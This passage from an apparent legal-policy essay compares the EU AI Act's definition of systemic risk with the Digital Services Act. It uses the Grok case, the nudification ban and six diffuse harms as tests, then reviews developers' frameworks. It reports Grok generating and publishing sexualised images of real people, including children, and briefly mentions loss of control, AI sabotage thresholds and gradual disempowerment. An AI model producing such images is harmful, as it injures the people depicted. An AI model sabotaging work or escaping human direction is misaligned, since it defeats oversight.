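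Palumbo believes that the DSA and the AI Act may differ less in practice than their wording suggests. The AI Act's list of interests is effectively open, though it looks closed, because "society as a whole" is so broad. Since both laws rest on the same treaty article, a risk "in the Union" and a risk with an impact "on the Union market" may also mean much the same thing. This is plausible for the interests the laws protect, but Palumbo gives little weight to the word "specific" in Article 3(65), the condition a provider would be most likely to use to argue that a harm to society isn't covered.

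### Does the DSA identify systemic risk better?

Hacker and colleagues argue that it does, mainly because platform law lacks the AI Act's two extra conditions. A platform that is no longer technically advanced must still assess its risks as long as it has enough users.

Hacker and colleagues use hallucinations, the false statements that language models present confidently, to show how far the laws can differ. If a very large search engine puts AI answers with wrong voting procedures above its results, the risk falls under civic discourse and elections in platform law. False statements about a person can fall under fundamental rights. Under the AI Act, the model's provider could point out that newer models tend to hallucinate less, which makes it hard to call the risk specific to the most advanced models. A counterargument is that the remaining errors are more convincing, but they consider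 this "a narrow road" at best.

But the DSA also has gaps. It covers hallucinations only where a designated platform or search engine has built AI into its service. A standalone chatbot can have a very large audience without being a platform or search engine, and Hacker and colleagues mention that the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT Search. The DSA's duties also apply only once a service has a large audience, whereas the AI Act requires a model's provider to assess risks before release, which is an advantage when a harm is difficult to undo. Article 34 of the DSA also doesn't name the environment, whereas the Code of Practice does.

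The AI Act and the DSA also address risks that spread in different directions. Hacker and colleagues describe risk as spreading horizontally between a platform's users and vertically from a model into products. A biased model in recruitment software spreads risk vertically, and the DSA may never apply to it. So it seems fairer to say that the DSA has the better definition, but that its duties apply to different companies.

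### Who decides what an open list means?

Critics of the DSA object that an open list without a definition leaves too much to negotiation. Hacker and colleagues summarise several of these critics' arguments. The legal scholar Rachel Griffin argues that turning broad values into concrete measures involves political choices and power struggles among platforms, regulators, experts and civil society. Others ask which system a company should assess: the whole platform, its recommender system, its advertising tools or something wider. Katharina Kaesling and Annegret Wolf use environmental harm to show how hard it is to distinguish a systemic risk from a local one.

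Palumbo develops the political objection furthest. EU law, including data protection law, already required companies to assess risks to fundamental rights. Those rights are hard to measure, but they are legal concepts that courts have interpreted for decades. "Civic discourse" isn't such a concept, and people with different politics will disagree about what damages it.

A platform may decide that misleading but lawful posts about a candidate threaten an election, and show them to fewer people. It has then weighed its users' freedom of expression against a public interest, a choice that Palumbo thinks normally belongs to legislators or public authorities. Palumbo calls this power "quasi-regulatory". In their published risk reports, major platforms already describe restrictions on lawful content as a way to reduce systemic risk. Martin Husovec, a specialist in platform law, argues that the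 DSA doesn't allow the Commission to impose new restrictions on particular kinds of content, but the European courts have not decided whether it can.

The Commission still has plenty of influence, because it supervises the companies and can steer them before and after they decide. Palumbo worries that outsiders may then be unable to tell whether a restriction was the company's idea or the Commission's. The legal concern goes back to *Meroni*, a 1950s case in which the Court of Justice limited the powers that EU institutions may delegate to private bodies. Palumbo argues that somebody needs to examine whether the DSA or the AI Act breaches these limits, but doesn't claim that either does.

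This criticism is serious, but it applies to the AI Act too. "Society as a whole" is at least as vague as "civic discourse", and a model's provider also makes political choices, such as which questions about a candidate its model will refuse to answer. The AI Act's specificity condition limits how many risks a provider must manage, but it doesn't help the provider decide what counts as harm to a democracy. The DSA at least names elections and gender-based violence in a binding article, so a company can't easily claim it didn't know they mattered.

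### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs, and Grok published the results on X. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. The Center separately estimated three million images of women and children, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. These figures cover different groups, so they don't necessarily conflict. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images showing child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

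On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the DSA. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation concerns two duties. The first is to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of adding Grok to X, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being. The Commission said these risks "seem to have materialised". The second is to send the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing a feature that critically affects the platform's risks. The Commission also extended its December 2023 investigation of X to examine the platform's recommender systems.

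Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X produced under the DSA and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. Based on the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. One of the reports discussed child sexual abuse material in general, but rated its spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

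The gap in X's reports shows a weakness of self-assessment that the AI Act shares. A company that decides what its own assessment covers can leave out the riskiest part without arguing that the risk is small, even if the law clearly lists the harms.

The investigation has so far produced no known decision, and on 3 December 2026 Vergnolle still described its outcome as open. Two other developments do not settle the Grok case. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the DSA, and in July 2026 it provisionally accepted changes that X had proposed after a fine, as the news agency dpa-AFX (2026) reported in *EU-Verfahren*.

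Proceedings under the DSA are often slow, and some have lasted for years. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report, counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach since the Commission began supervising large platforms in April 2023, but fines against only three companies (X, Temu and AliExpress). The Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake. That is reasonable, but slow proceedings don't help someone whose picture is already circulating.

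### A ban in the AI Act

While the investigation continued, legislators chose a more direct remedy. The AI Omnibus, the law that postponed the rules for high-risk systems, was already under negotiation, and members of the European Parliament wanted to use it to ban AI systems that make sexually explicit or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Their version, described in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, exempted systems with effective safety measures against such images. The Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, and the European Commission welcomed it in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026).

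The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, companies may not place an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating such content, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. Deployers, meaning those who use AI systems professionally, may not use them to create it.

The second part matters most for Grok, the product that caused the outcry. Grok is a general chatbot, so a ban limited to apps built for undressing people would have missed it. The wording leaves some uncertainty about which safety measures are "reasonable". The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

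The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, compared with 3% for breaching the systemic risk duties. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. When Parliament voted on the final text, it was still unclear how they would divide the work, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*.

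On the same day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services. These requests can lead to formal investigations but don't mean a company has broken the law, as Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* explains.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce its existing ones. The existing rules look sufficient as written for Grok on X, since Article 34 of the DSA names illegal content and gender-based violence, and X was within its scope. But the DSA's systemic-risk duties don't apply to a small company that sells an undressing app to a few thousand people. Euronews (2026) reports that, before the ban, EU law treated such images mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, and no single law specifically prohibited making them. The ban therefore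 closes a gap, even if it adds little in the Grok case, which prompted it.

### When DSA compliance stands in for AI Act duties

Grok on X is both an AI product and part of a very large platform, so the AI Act and the DSA could both apply to the same harm. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplicate work. Very large platforms and search engines already have to manage systemic risks under the DSA, so when a model or AI system is embedded in one, the corresponding duties under the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover emerge and are identified in the model.

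The presumption works well if the platform has done its assessment properly. A search engine that has already studied how its AI answers might mislead voters would gain little from writing a second report. But the presumption could fail in a case like Grok's. The DSA clearly covers the spread of sexualised images, so on a literal reading the exception for uncovered risks wouldn't apply. The AI Act duties would then count as fulfilled, even though X's annual reports had never assessed Grok.

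A court could avoid this result. Palumbo describes the presumption as a consequence of *complying* with the DSA, and a platform that leaves a major feature out of its assessment has arguably not complied. Evidence can also normally rebut a presumption. A recital can't remove a duty that Article 55 imposes.

Another limit of the presumption is that Grok is also available outside X. An assessment of risks on X wouldn't cover what people do with Grok elsewhere, or what happens when another firm builds a product on the model. It would make sense to apply the presumption only to the model's use within the platform, but recital 118 doesn't explicitly limit it that way.

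Hacker and colleagues think the presumption is defensible only if the platform assesses the combination of AI and platform, and they propose a "reciprocal risk analysis" with three parts. The platform would examine how AI changes its existing risks, the AI assessment would take account of the platform where people use the model, and both would look for risks that exist only because the two have merged. Grok on X illustrates the third part. An image generator without an audience can harm the people in the pictures, but on X, Grok also published the pictures and showed users how easily they could make more.

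The Commission's proposal for the AI Omnibus relied even more on the DSA. According to Hacker and colleagues, a recital in the proposal left advance investigations of such combined services only to the Commission's DSA team. A single team would then handle each case, but it would also be more important for platforms to include AI features in their DSA reports.

### Why other rules dealt with a harm in the Code

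The Code of Practice lists such images among the harms signatories must consider, and xAI had signed the relevant chapter. Yet the Commission opened its public case under the DSA, and the legislators responded with a ban.

Timing was part of the reason. The AI Office could not enforce the duties on systemic risk until August 2026, months after the images appeared, whereas the DSA investigation could begin at once. But timing probably wasn't the only reason, because in its announcement on 2 December, four months after the AI Office gained its powers, the Commission relied on the new ban and the DSA and did not mention the duties on systemic risk.

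The AI Act's definition of systemic risk was another obstacle, because less advanced image models can also undress people in photographs. The Commission would probably have to prove that a more advanced model makes the harm markedly greater. Under the DSA, it only has to prove that X failed to assess or reduce a risk named in Article 34. Whether the ban applies depends on what a system is for and whether it has reasonable safety measures.

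The DSA also suited this case better because much of the damage came from publication on X. A platform can remove images, restrict a feature or change what its recommender system promotes. A model's provider can make the model refuse requests for such images, but it can't take down those already on someone else's platform.

To the extent that these alternatives worked, they did so because the harm was easy to recognise. Each case had a victim and an identifiable output, and much of the content was plainly illegal. Legislators can ban a system that undresses people in images without measuring its effect on society. They could hardly write a similar ban on making people trust the news less, or on making governments depend on three companies. For harms like these, a duty to assess and reduce risk may be the only realistic legal tool. The DSA imposes such a duty on large platforms, but when the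 harm comes from a model used outside those platforms, much more depends on Article 3(65).

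## Do diffuse structural harms meet the legal test?

Six harms are useful test cases for Article 3(65): large-scale discrimination, false output that weakens shared knowledge, environmental damage, the loss of entry-level work, concentration of power, and a gradual loss of human influence over institutions. All six can occur without an accident or an attack, and none has its own entry on the Code's compulsory list.

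The table assesses each harm on five questions. Three come from the definition: whether the harm is specific to high-impact capabilities, whether it affects the Union market, and whether it can spread along the value chain. On specificity, the table follows the reading that a risk counts if the most advanced models make it markedly greater. The other two questions, whether the harm can be traced to one model and whether it can be measured before release, are not in the definition. They matter because the duty falls on individual providers, which assess their own models and do much of that work before release.

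| Harm | Specific to high-impact capabilities? | Affects the Union market? | Spreads along the value chain? | Traceable to one model? | Measurable before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Arguable; the evidence is mixed | Yes | Yes | A model's own bias, yes; the effect of bias that models share, no | Largely |
| False output that weakens shared knowledge | Doubtful | Probably | Yes | Single errors, yes; the wider effect, no | Error rates, yes; the wider effect, no |
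| Environmental damage | Probably | Probably | Arguable | Energy use, yes; the resulting damage, no | Training, yes; later use, only by forecast |
| Loss of entry-level work | Plausible | Yes | Yes | No | Ability to do the work, yes; lost jobs, no |
| Concentration of power | Plausible | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Hardly |
| Loss of human influence | Plausible, if it is foreseeable at all | Probably | Yes | No | No |

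So the definition can probably cover most of these harms, but often not the ones a provider is best placed to study. The loss of entry-level work fits the definition better than false output does, but a provider can test a new model for false output before release and has no test for the jobs employers will stop advertising.

Hacker and colleagues sort systemic risks from AI by where they arise, which helps to explain the trouble with attribution. They distinguish four levels:

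- a single model that many firms adopt;
- several models that fail in the same way;
- a model built into a large platform, as with Grok on X;
- a model built into an institution, such as a police force that decides where to patrol by using predictions from biased records.

The AI Act's duties best suit the level of a single model. Hacker and colleagues don't assign their test cases to levels, and most of the six harms would arise at more than one level.

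### What counts as harm to society

The definition covers harm to "society as a whole", which assumes that a society can suffer harm in its own right. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha defends this idea in *Beyond the individual* (2021). She distinguishes harm to a person, harm to a group of people, and harm to an interest everybody shares, such as fair elections or equality before the law.

Suppose thousands of voters each see a slightly misleading message written for them. Each voter loses very little, may never find out, and may not care, but the election may still be unfair. Smuha therefore thinks the law shouldn't rely on injured individuals to complain. She takes environmental law as a model because it provides for public monitoring and gives people access to information and to the courts even when the damage isn't theirs alone.

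The main difficulty is deciding what the shared interest is, as with "civic discourse" in the DSA. A regulator that doesn't have to identify a victim could end up enforcing its own opinion of that interest. This worry is more serious for "shared knowledge" than for equal treatment, which the law has already defined.

Researchers have called all six harms systemic, but that doesn't settle whether they meet the legal test. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) derives 13 categories of risk from 86 documents, selected from 1,781. The categories include discrimination, information, the environment, the economy and power. Its "irreversible change" category covers lasting damage to social structures and human relationships, which is close to a loss of human influence.

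The taxonomy describes risks that academics have written about, but Uuk and colleagues didn't assess whether any of them is plausible. The taxonomy also isn't independent support for a broad reading of the Act. Uuk and colleagues quote the Act's definition and say they adopt it, but in practice they treat any large-scale risk to society as systemic. They took some of their search terms from the Act's examples and didn't exclude papers about risks that older models pose just as much.

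The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) uses a narrower scheme of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's division into misuse, accident and structure. The report's part on systemic risks has sections on the labour market and on human autonomy, mainly how relying on AI affects people's own thinking and decisions. It puts false output under malfunctions. The 2025 edition also treated market concentration and risks to the environment as systemic, but the 2026 edition concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of capabilities.

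The two publications therefore use "systemic" for different things, and neither uses it quite as the Act does. For example, a biological attack can be a systemic risk under the Act, but the *International AI Safety Report* classifies it as malicious use.

### Discrimination and the errors that models share

Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk under the AI Act, although they call the research on bias and model size mixed. Training with human or AI feedback can reduce some explicit biases in larger models. But implicit bias, which shows in a model's associations rather than its open statements, seems to increase with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT families.

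Since this evidence doesn't settle the matter, they also rely on how people use the models. Firms deploy the most advanced models for more purposes and users trust them more, so the same bias does more damage. A provider could object that this argument is about reach, which the definition already counts under market impact. The answer would depend largely on why firms chose the model. If they chose it because it is more capable, the extra harm does come from its capabilities, though indirectly. If it came free with their office software, the link between its capabilities and the harm is much weaker.

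The market condition is fairly easy to meet, because biased hiring keeps employers from matching people to suitable jobs, and biased credit scoring restricts some groups' access to capital.

Bias that several models share is a harder problem, and there is now decent evidence that models make many of the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

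This last finding may help meet the specificity requirement. If models share more of their mistakes as they improve, the risk that one group is rejected everywhere could be much greater with advanced models, even if each model is less biased than its predecessor. But accuracy on multiple-choice questions is only a rough measure of capability, and the models studied date from 2024 or earlier.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms' preferences had been random and independent, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable.

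In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested whether such exclusion falls more heavily on some groups. They gave ten open models a job vacancy and two applicants, and asked which applicant to interview, varying one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age. They compared each model's "base" version with the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions, and collected 121,600 decisions from each version of each model.

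An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival most of the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for the base versions and 17.3% for the further-trained versions. In the further-trained versions, it averaged 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones. Most of the overall increase came from the models agreeing about skills and experience, which employers would welcome. The difference between age groups came from bias, as the further training had shifted eight of the ten models against older applicants.

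The study offers evidence for both sides of the legal argument. The largest model had 35 billion parameters, far fewer than most frontier models, so a model can produce this harm without high-impact capabilities. But the study also shows a shared bias that each provider would see only in part. A provider testing its own model would have found a disadvantage for older applicants of between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. It could not have found the 17.3% figure, which can only be calculated by comparing the ten models. Bone and colleagues conclude that auditing models in isolation is not enough and propose standardised bias audits by a central regulator.

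It is less clear than these figures suggest that shared errors harm society as a whole. Kim and colleagues ran a second simulation in which each firm could hire only one person and kept making offers until it filled the post. When all firms used the same model, applicants who found jobs liked them better on average, because the favourites received several offers and could choose. Roughly the same number of people found work either way. But the average excludes people who found no job, and if they are disproportionately old, better matches for the others don't resolve a complaint about unequal treatment.

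### False output and shared knowledge

The main obstacle to treating false output as a systemic risk is that the most advanced models tend to make fewer false statements than older ones. Hacker and colleagues therefore doubt that the Act covers this harm. They cite a study that found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are now very old, so only the direction of change matters.

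They don't apply their argument about deployment to false output, though it seems to work as well there as it does for discrimination. Suppose a new model gets 2% of its answers wrong, compared with 4% for its predecessor, but people ask it ten times as many questions. It will produce five times as many false answers. If wider use counts towards specificity for discrimination, it should count for false output too, and if it counts for neither, their case for discrimination is weaker.

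A further argument concerns correlated errors, where different models make the same mistakes. Checking one model's answer against another's helps if the two make different mistakes, but the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that this check becomes less useful as models improve. There would be fewer errors, but a larger share of them would go undetected and pass into school essays, news reports and later training data. No one has shown that this happens on a scale that damages public knowledge, so the argument remains weak under the Act's definition of systemic risk.

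ChatGPT once falsely connected a Norwegian man to the murder of children. This harmed him gravely, but Hacker and colleagues don't think such an exceptional case is systemic. In their framework, false output becomes systemic when it erodes trust in sources of information generally, including evidence in court. A provider can measure how often its model is wrong, but it can't test before release how much the model will reduce people's trust in what they read.

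The Act's rules for high-risk systems close part of the gap by requiring providers to manage the risk of false output, but they do not apply to most ordinary chatbots.

### Environmental damage

Environmental damage is almost the opposite case, because a provider can measure its own contribution fairly well. It knows how much electricity a training run used and can estimate how much electricity and water each answer will require. It can't be sure how many people will use the model.

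Hacker and colleagues consider environmental harm a systemic risk under the AI Act. Computing needs typically grow with model size, and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, need even more energy. Less advanced models also damage the environment, but the most advanced ones do disproportionately more damage. To show an effect on the Union market, they cite work by the European Environment Agency and the European Central Bank on the economic risks of climate change.

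Two parts of this reasoning need more support. First, the definition requires a risk specific to a model's *capabilities*, but the damage comes from what the model consumes, whatever it can do. The connection to capabilities is closest for reasoning models, which give better answers by computing for longer. Second, the evidence on the market concerns climate change as a whole, to which one model contributes a tiny part, so a provider could deny that its own model has a significant impact.

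Hacker and colleagues also don't discuss how environmental damage spreads along the value chain. Emissions don't pass from a model into a recruitment product as a bias does, so the better argument is probably that each product built on the model increases demand for computation, and the damage therefore grows as the model is used more widely.

Still, environmental law shows that regulators can limit a harm even when it has many contributors. They cap how much each factory pollutes, which they can measure, without having to trace specific damage to a specific factory. A factory can't escape its limit by showing that the river would be dirty anyway. This approach needs a unit for measuring each contribution, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide. Electricity use provides one for AI, but nothing comparable exists for lost jobs or lost trust.

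### Entry-level work

The best evidence on young workers comes from the August 2026 update of a Stanford University study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The study uses payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, to compare occupations that are highly exposed to AI, such as software development, with less exposed ones.

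They found no widespread loss of jobs. But from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

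Employment of young people fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, rather than because they dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements the worker. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing some junior work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless do not conclude that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it emerged before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. The sample also has too many large firms and occupations exposed to AI to represent the whole economy.

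Other economists think remote work explains more of the fall in junior hiring than AI does. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million online job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, so the two effects are easy to confuse. When they estimated the effects separately, much higher exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI often fell to nearly zero.

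A working paper by the economist Joshua Mask also found no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026). The timing also supports the sceptics, since the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, as the newsletter Forked Lightning points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

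Brynjolfsson and colleagues can reply that their gap persists when they control for remote work and was still widening in mid-2026. The two sides may disagree partly because they measure different things. The Stanford figures cover young people employed at a fixed set of firms, while Lambert and Schindler look at the junior share of hiring and at job advertisements. Both may also be partly right. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine digital tasks, which made them easier to hand to AI. If so, it may be impossible to say exactly how much of the decline is due to AI, because neither change would have had the same effect alone.

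This uncertainty does not exclude the harm from the definition, which covers reasonably foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. Work is plainly part of the market. A model that can complete longer and harder tasks can presumably replace more junior staff than its predecessor, so the harm at least plausibly meets the specificity requirement. The effect would spread through every product that employers buy.

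In practice, though, these studies can't separate the effects of different providers' models. The Stanford measures rate occupations by how far language models could do their tasks, or by how people use Anthropic's Claude, but don't record which employer bought which model. Even if everyone agreed that AI had caused the whole 19% gap, nobody could divide it among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A provider might also argue, with some justification, that employers would have used a rival's model if its own had not existed.

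A provider can test before release whether its model does a junior analyst's work as well as a junior analyst does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which AI systems matched or outperformed professionals nearly half the time. Such tests provide useful information about the source of the risk, but whether an employer then hires no analysts, or hires more because analysis has become cheaper, depends on the employer and its customers. The evidence also comes from the US, Britain, Canada and Australia, while the duty concerns risks in the EU.

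### Power and human influence

Concentration of power fits the specificity requirement fairly well. A company gains little power from a model that is no better than one anybody can download, but much more if governments and firms need its model because no other is as capable. The effect on the market is obvious, and dependence spreads along the value chain almost by definition.

A provider could answer that power comes from things other than a model's capabilities, such as data centres, cash and existing customers. This is partly true, and it would make the harm less specific to those capabilities. But both explanations can be true, since the company with the most computing power is also likely to build the most capable model.

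Harm can sometimes be attributed to a single provider, as when a tax authority runs on that provider's model. Attribution is harder when three firms hold power together, because each can say that it has competitors. A provider might estimate dependence before release from sales of its earlier models, but the assessment would be awkward for it, because the evidence of harm would largely be evidence of its own commercial success.

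Loss of human influence over institutions is the most speculative of the six. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out the main argument, observing that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If most revenue came from firms run by AI, that reason would weaken, and people might gradually lose influence over decisions that affect them, through steps that could each look sensible to whoever took them.

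Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. It therefore differs from the Code's compulsory risk of loss of control, which concerns humans who can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model. A provider could show that it fully controls its model without addressing gradual disempowerment.

One objection is that people don't hold influence only through their labour. Pensioners don't work, yet they are powerful in most democracies because they vote and own property. If AI systems obey their users, ordinary people could also use them to follow politics, organise and defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes and property rights depend on institutions that might also stop needing people. That is possible, but it adds another uncertain step to an already long argument.

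It is hard to show that diffuse structural harms meet the legal test because they come at the end of a long causal chain. The definition covers *reasonably foreseeable* effects, and a court would probably want more than a coherent account of how the next few decades might unfold. Early steps in the chain, such as a ministry losing the ability to check its software's decisions, would be much easier to foresee.

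In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues more broadly for taking early steps seriously. She contrasts a single catastrophe with an accumulation of smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability, which weaken a society until a moderate shock can make it collapse. On this view, dismissing each harm because it is small would be a mistake.

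But societies also recover and adapt by passing laws, changing habits and building new institutions, so small harms don't necessarily add up. Without some estimate of how fast harms accumulate and how fast societies repair them, almost any set of problems could count as the beginning of a collapse. The theory is a good reason to monitor several harms together, but a much weaker reason to expect catastrophe from any of them.

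A signatory to the Code has to consider its model's systemic risks together as well as one by one, but it does not have to add its own small risk to those of other providers. Uuk and colleagues describe systemic risks as cumulative and as rarely having a single source. If they are right, an assessment limited to one company's models will usually underestimate the risk.

Few people write on these subjects, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Kasirzadeh, for example, co-wrote both the paper by Hacker and colleagues and the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues.

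### What one provider could do

A duty to mitigate a risk makes sense only if the provider can reduce it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, also led by Uuk, surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. The results suggest that providers can reduce discrimination, one of the four risk areas covered. At least 62% of the experts expected external audits before release to reduce bias, and at least 91% thought each measure was technically feasible.

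The survey provides little evidence on most of the other harms. Its remaining areas were critical sectors, democratic processes, and serious threats to public health and safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The area of democratic processes overlaps with false output, but the researchers did not ask the experts about the environment, work or concentration of power, and they acknowledge that they invited no specialists in labour markets.

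The percentages are probably also too optimistic. The researchers told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that the provider carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited completed the survey, and fewer than 8% of the respondents worked in industry.

The experts' written comments are more informative about slow harms. Some thought that safety drills would work for sudden emergencies but not for bias or damage to democracy. Others doubted that outside auditors would detect slowly evolving risks. Several proposed giving different versions of a deployed model to different groups of users and comparing the effects, as social media companies do with their recommender systems. This could show whether one version makes people more dependent or worse informed, but not what happens to a labour market in which everyone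 uses some version.

To address shared bias, Bone and colleagues suggest that a provider acting alone could create its own data for the later stages of training, instead of using the same public datasets as everyone else. This might make models less alike, but they haven't tested this, and the provider would bear the whole cost of a benefit that depends on what its competitors do.

Providers could also help by publishing data. University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* includes a call for detailed records of AI adoption in workplaces, so that researchers can separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Anthropic already publishes data on the tasks people use Claude for, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to distinguish occupations where AI replaces work from those where it complements it. Other providers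 presumably hold similar records. If they released them by country and occupation, researchers could at least compare each model's use with changes in junior hiring in the EU.

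## How have AI developers applied the Code to effects on society?

The published frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google concentrate on the Code's four named risks. None sets a threshold for discrimination or for dependence on a few companies. OpenAI and Google are still in the early stages of work on harmful manipulation, the named risk closest to a harm to society.

### Who signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's list showed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the 21 probably have no model in the top tier, so the Safety and Security Chapter has little practical effect on them.

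The list of the Code's signatories has become shorter, but the large developers have stayed on it. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025. Accexible was still on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but was missing from it by September.

xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, accepted that part of the Code "promotes AI safety", but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The partial signature makes no difference to harms to society, because the search for other systemic risks is in the chapter that xAI signed. On paper, xAI has promised to consider discrimination and democratic processes just as OpenAI has.

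Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. TechInformed reported in 2025 that the company considered the Code too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path". No Chinese developer had signed at that point either. Meta still hadn't signed by the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba were also absent from the September list. The Act's duties still apply to any top-tier model that these companies sell in the EU.

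### What the published frameworks cover

Signatories send their full frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office, but don't always have to publish even a summary. Many companies also publish voluntary safety policies, and system cards that describe how they tested a new model. A public system card doesn't have to include everything the AI Office receives, although *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Model Reports as "basically system cards".

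OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, is both the company's framework under a Californian law on frontier AI and its public summary under the Code. OpenAI uses "systemic" for both the catastrophic risks in the Californian law and the systemic risks in the AI Act. Its definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI currently applies this definition to the four categories of risk that the Code names.

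Combining the two laws in this way makes diffuse harms easy to miss. If a model gave slightly bad financial advice to 10 million people and each of them lost $200, the total loss would be $2 billion, but there would be no single incident. OpenAI could count this as a severe harm, because its definition includes the figures for single incidents but isn't limited to them. However, none of its four categories would cover it.

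Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its voluntary ones. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, mainly for the Californian law. The announcement listed the risks of cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control. In an overview last updated in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) added harmful manipulation to that list, so the framework now seems to cover all four of the Code's named risks.

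Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and deals with catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The version of April 2026 has four thresholds:

- a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons;
- a model can help better-resourced groups to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 with such weapons;
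- people rely on AI systems so heavily that sabotage by those systems could make a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, robotics and AI itself.

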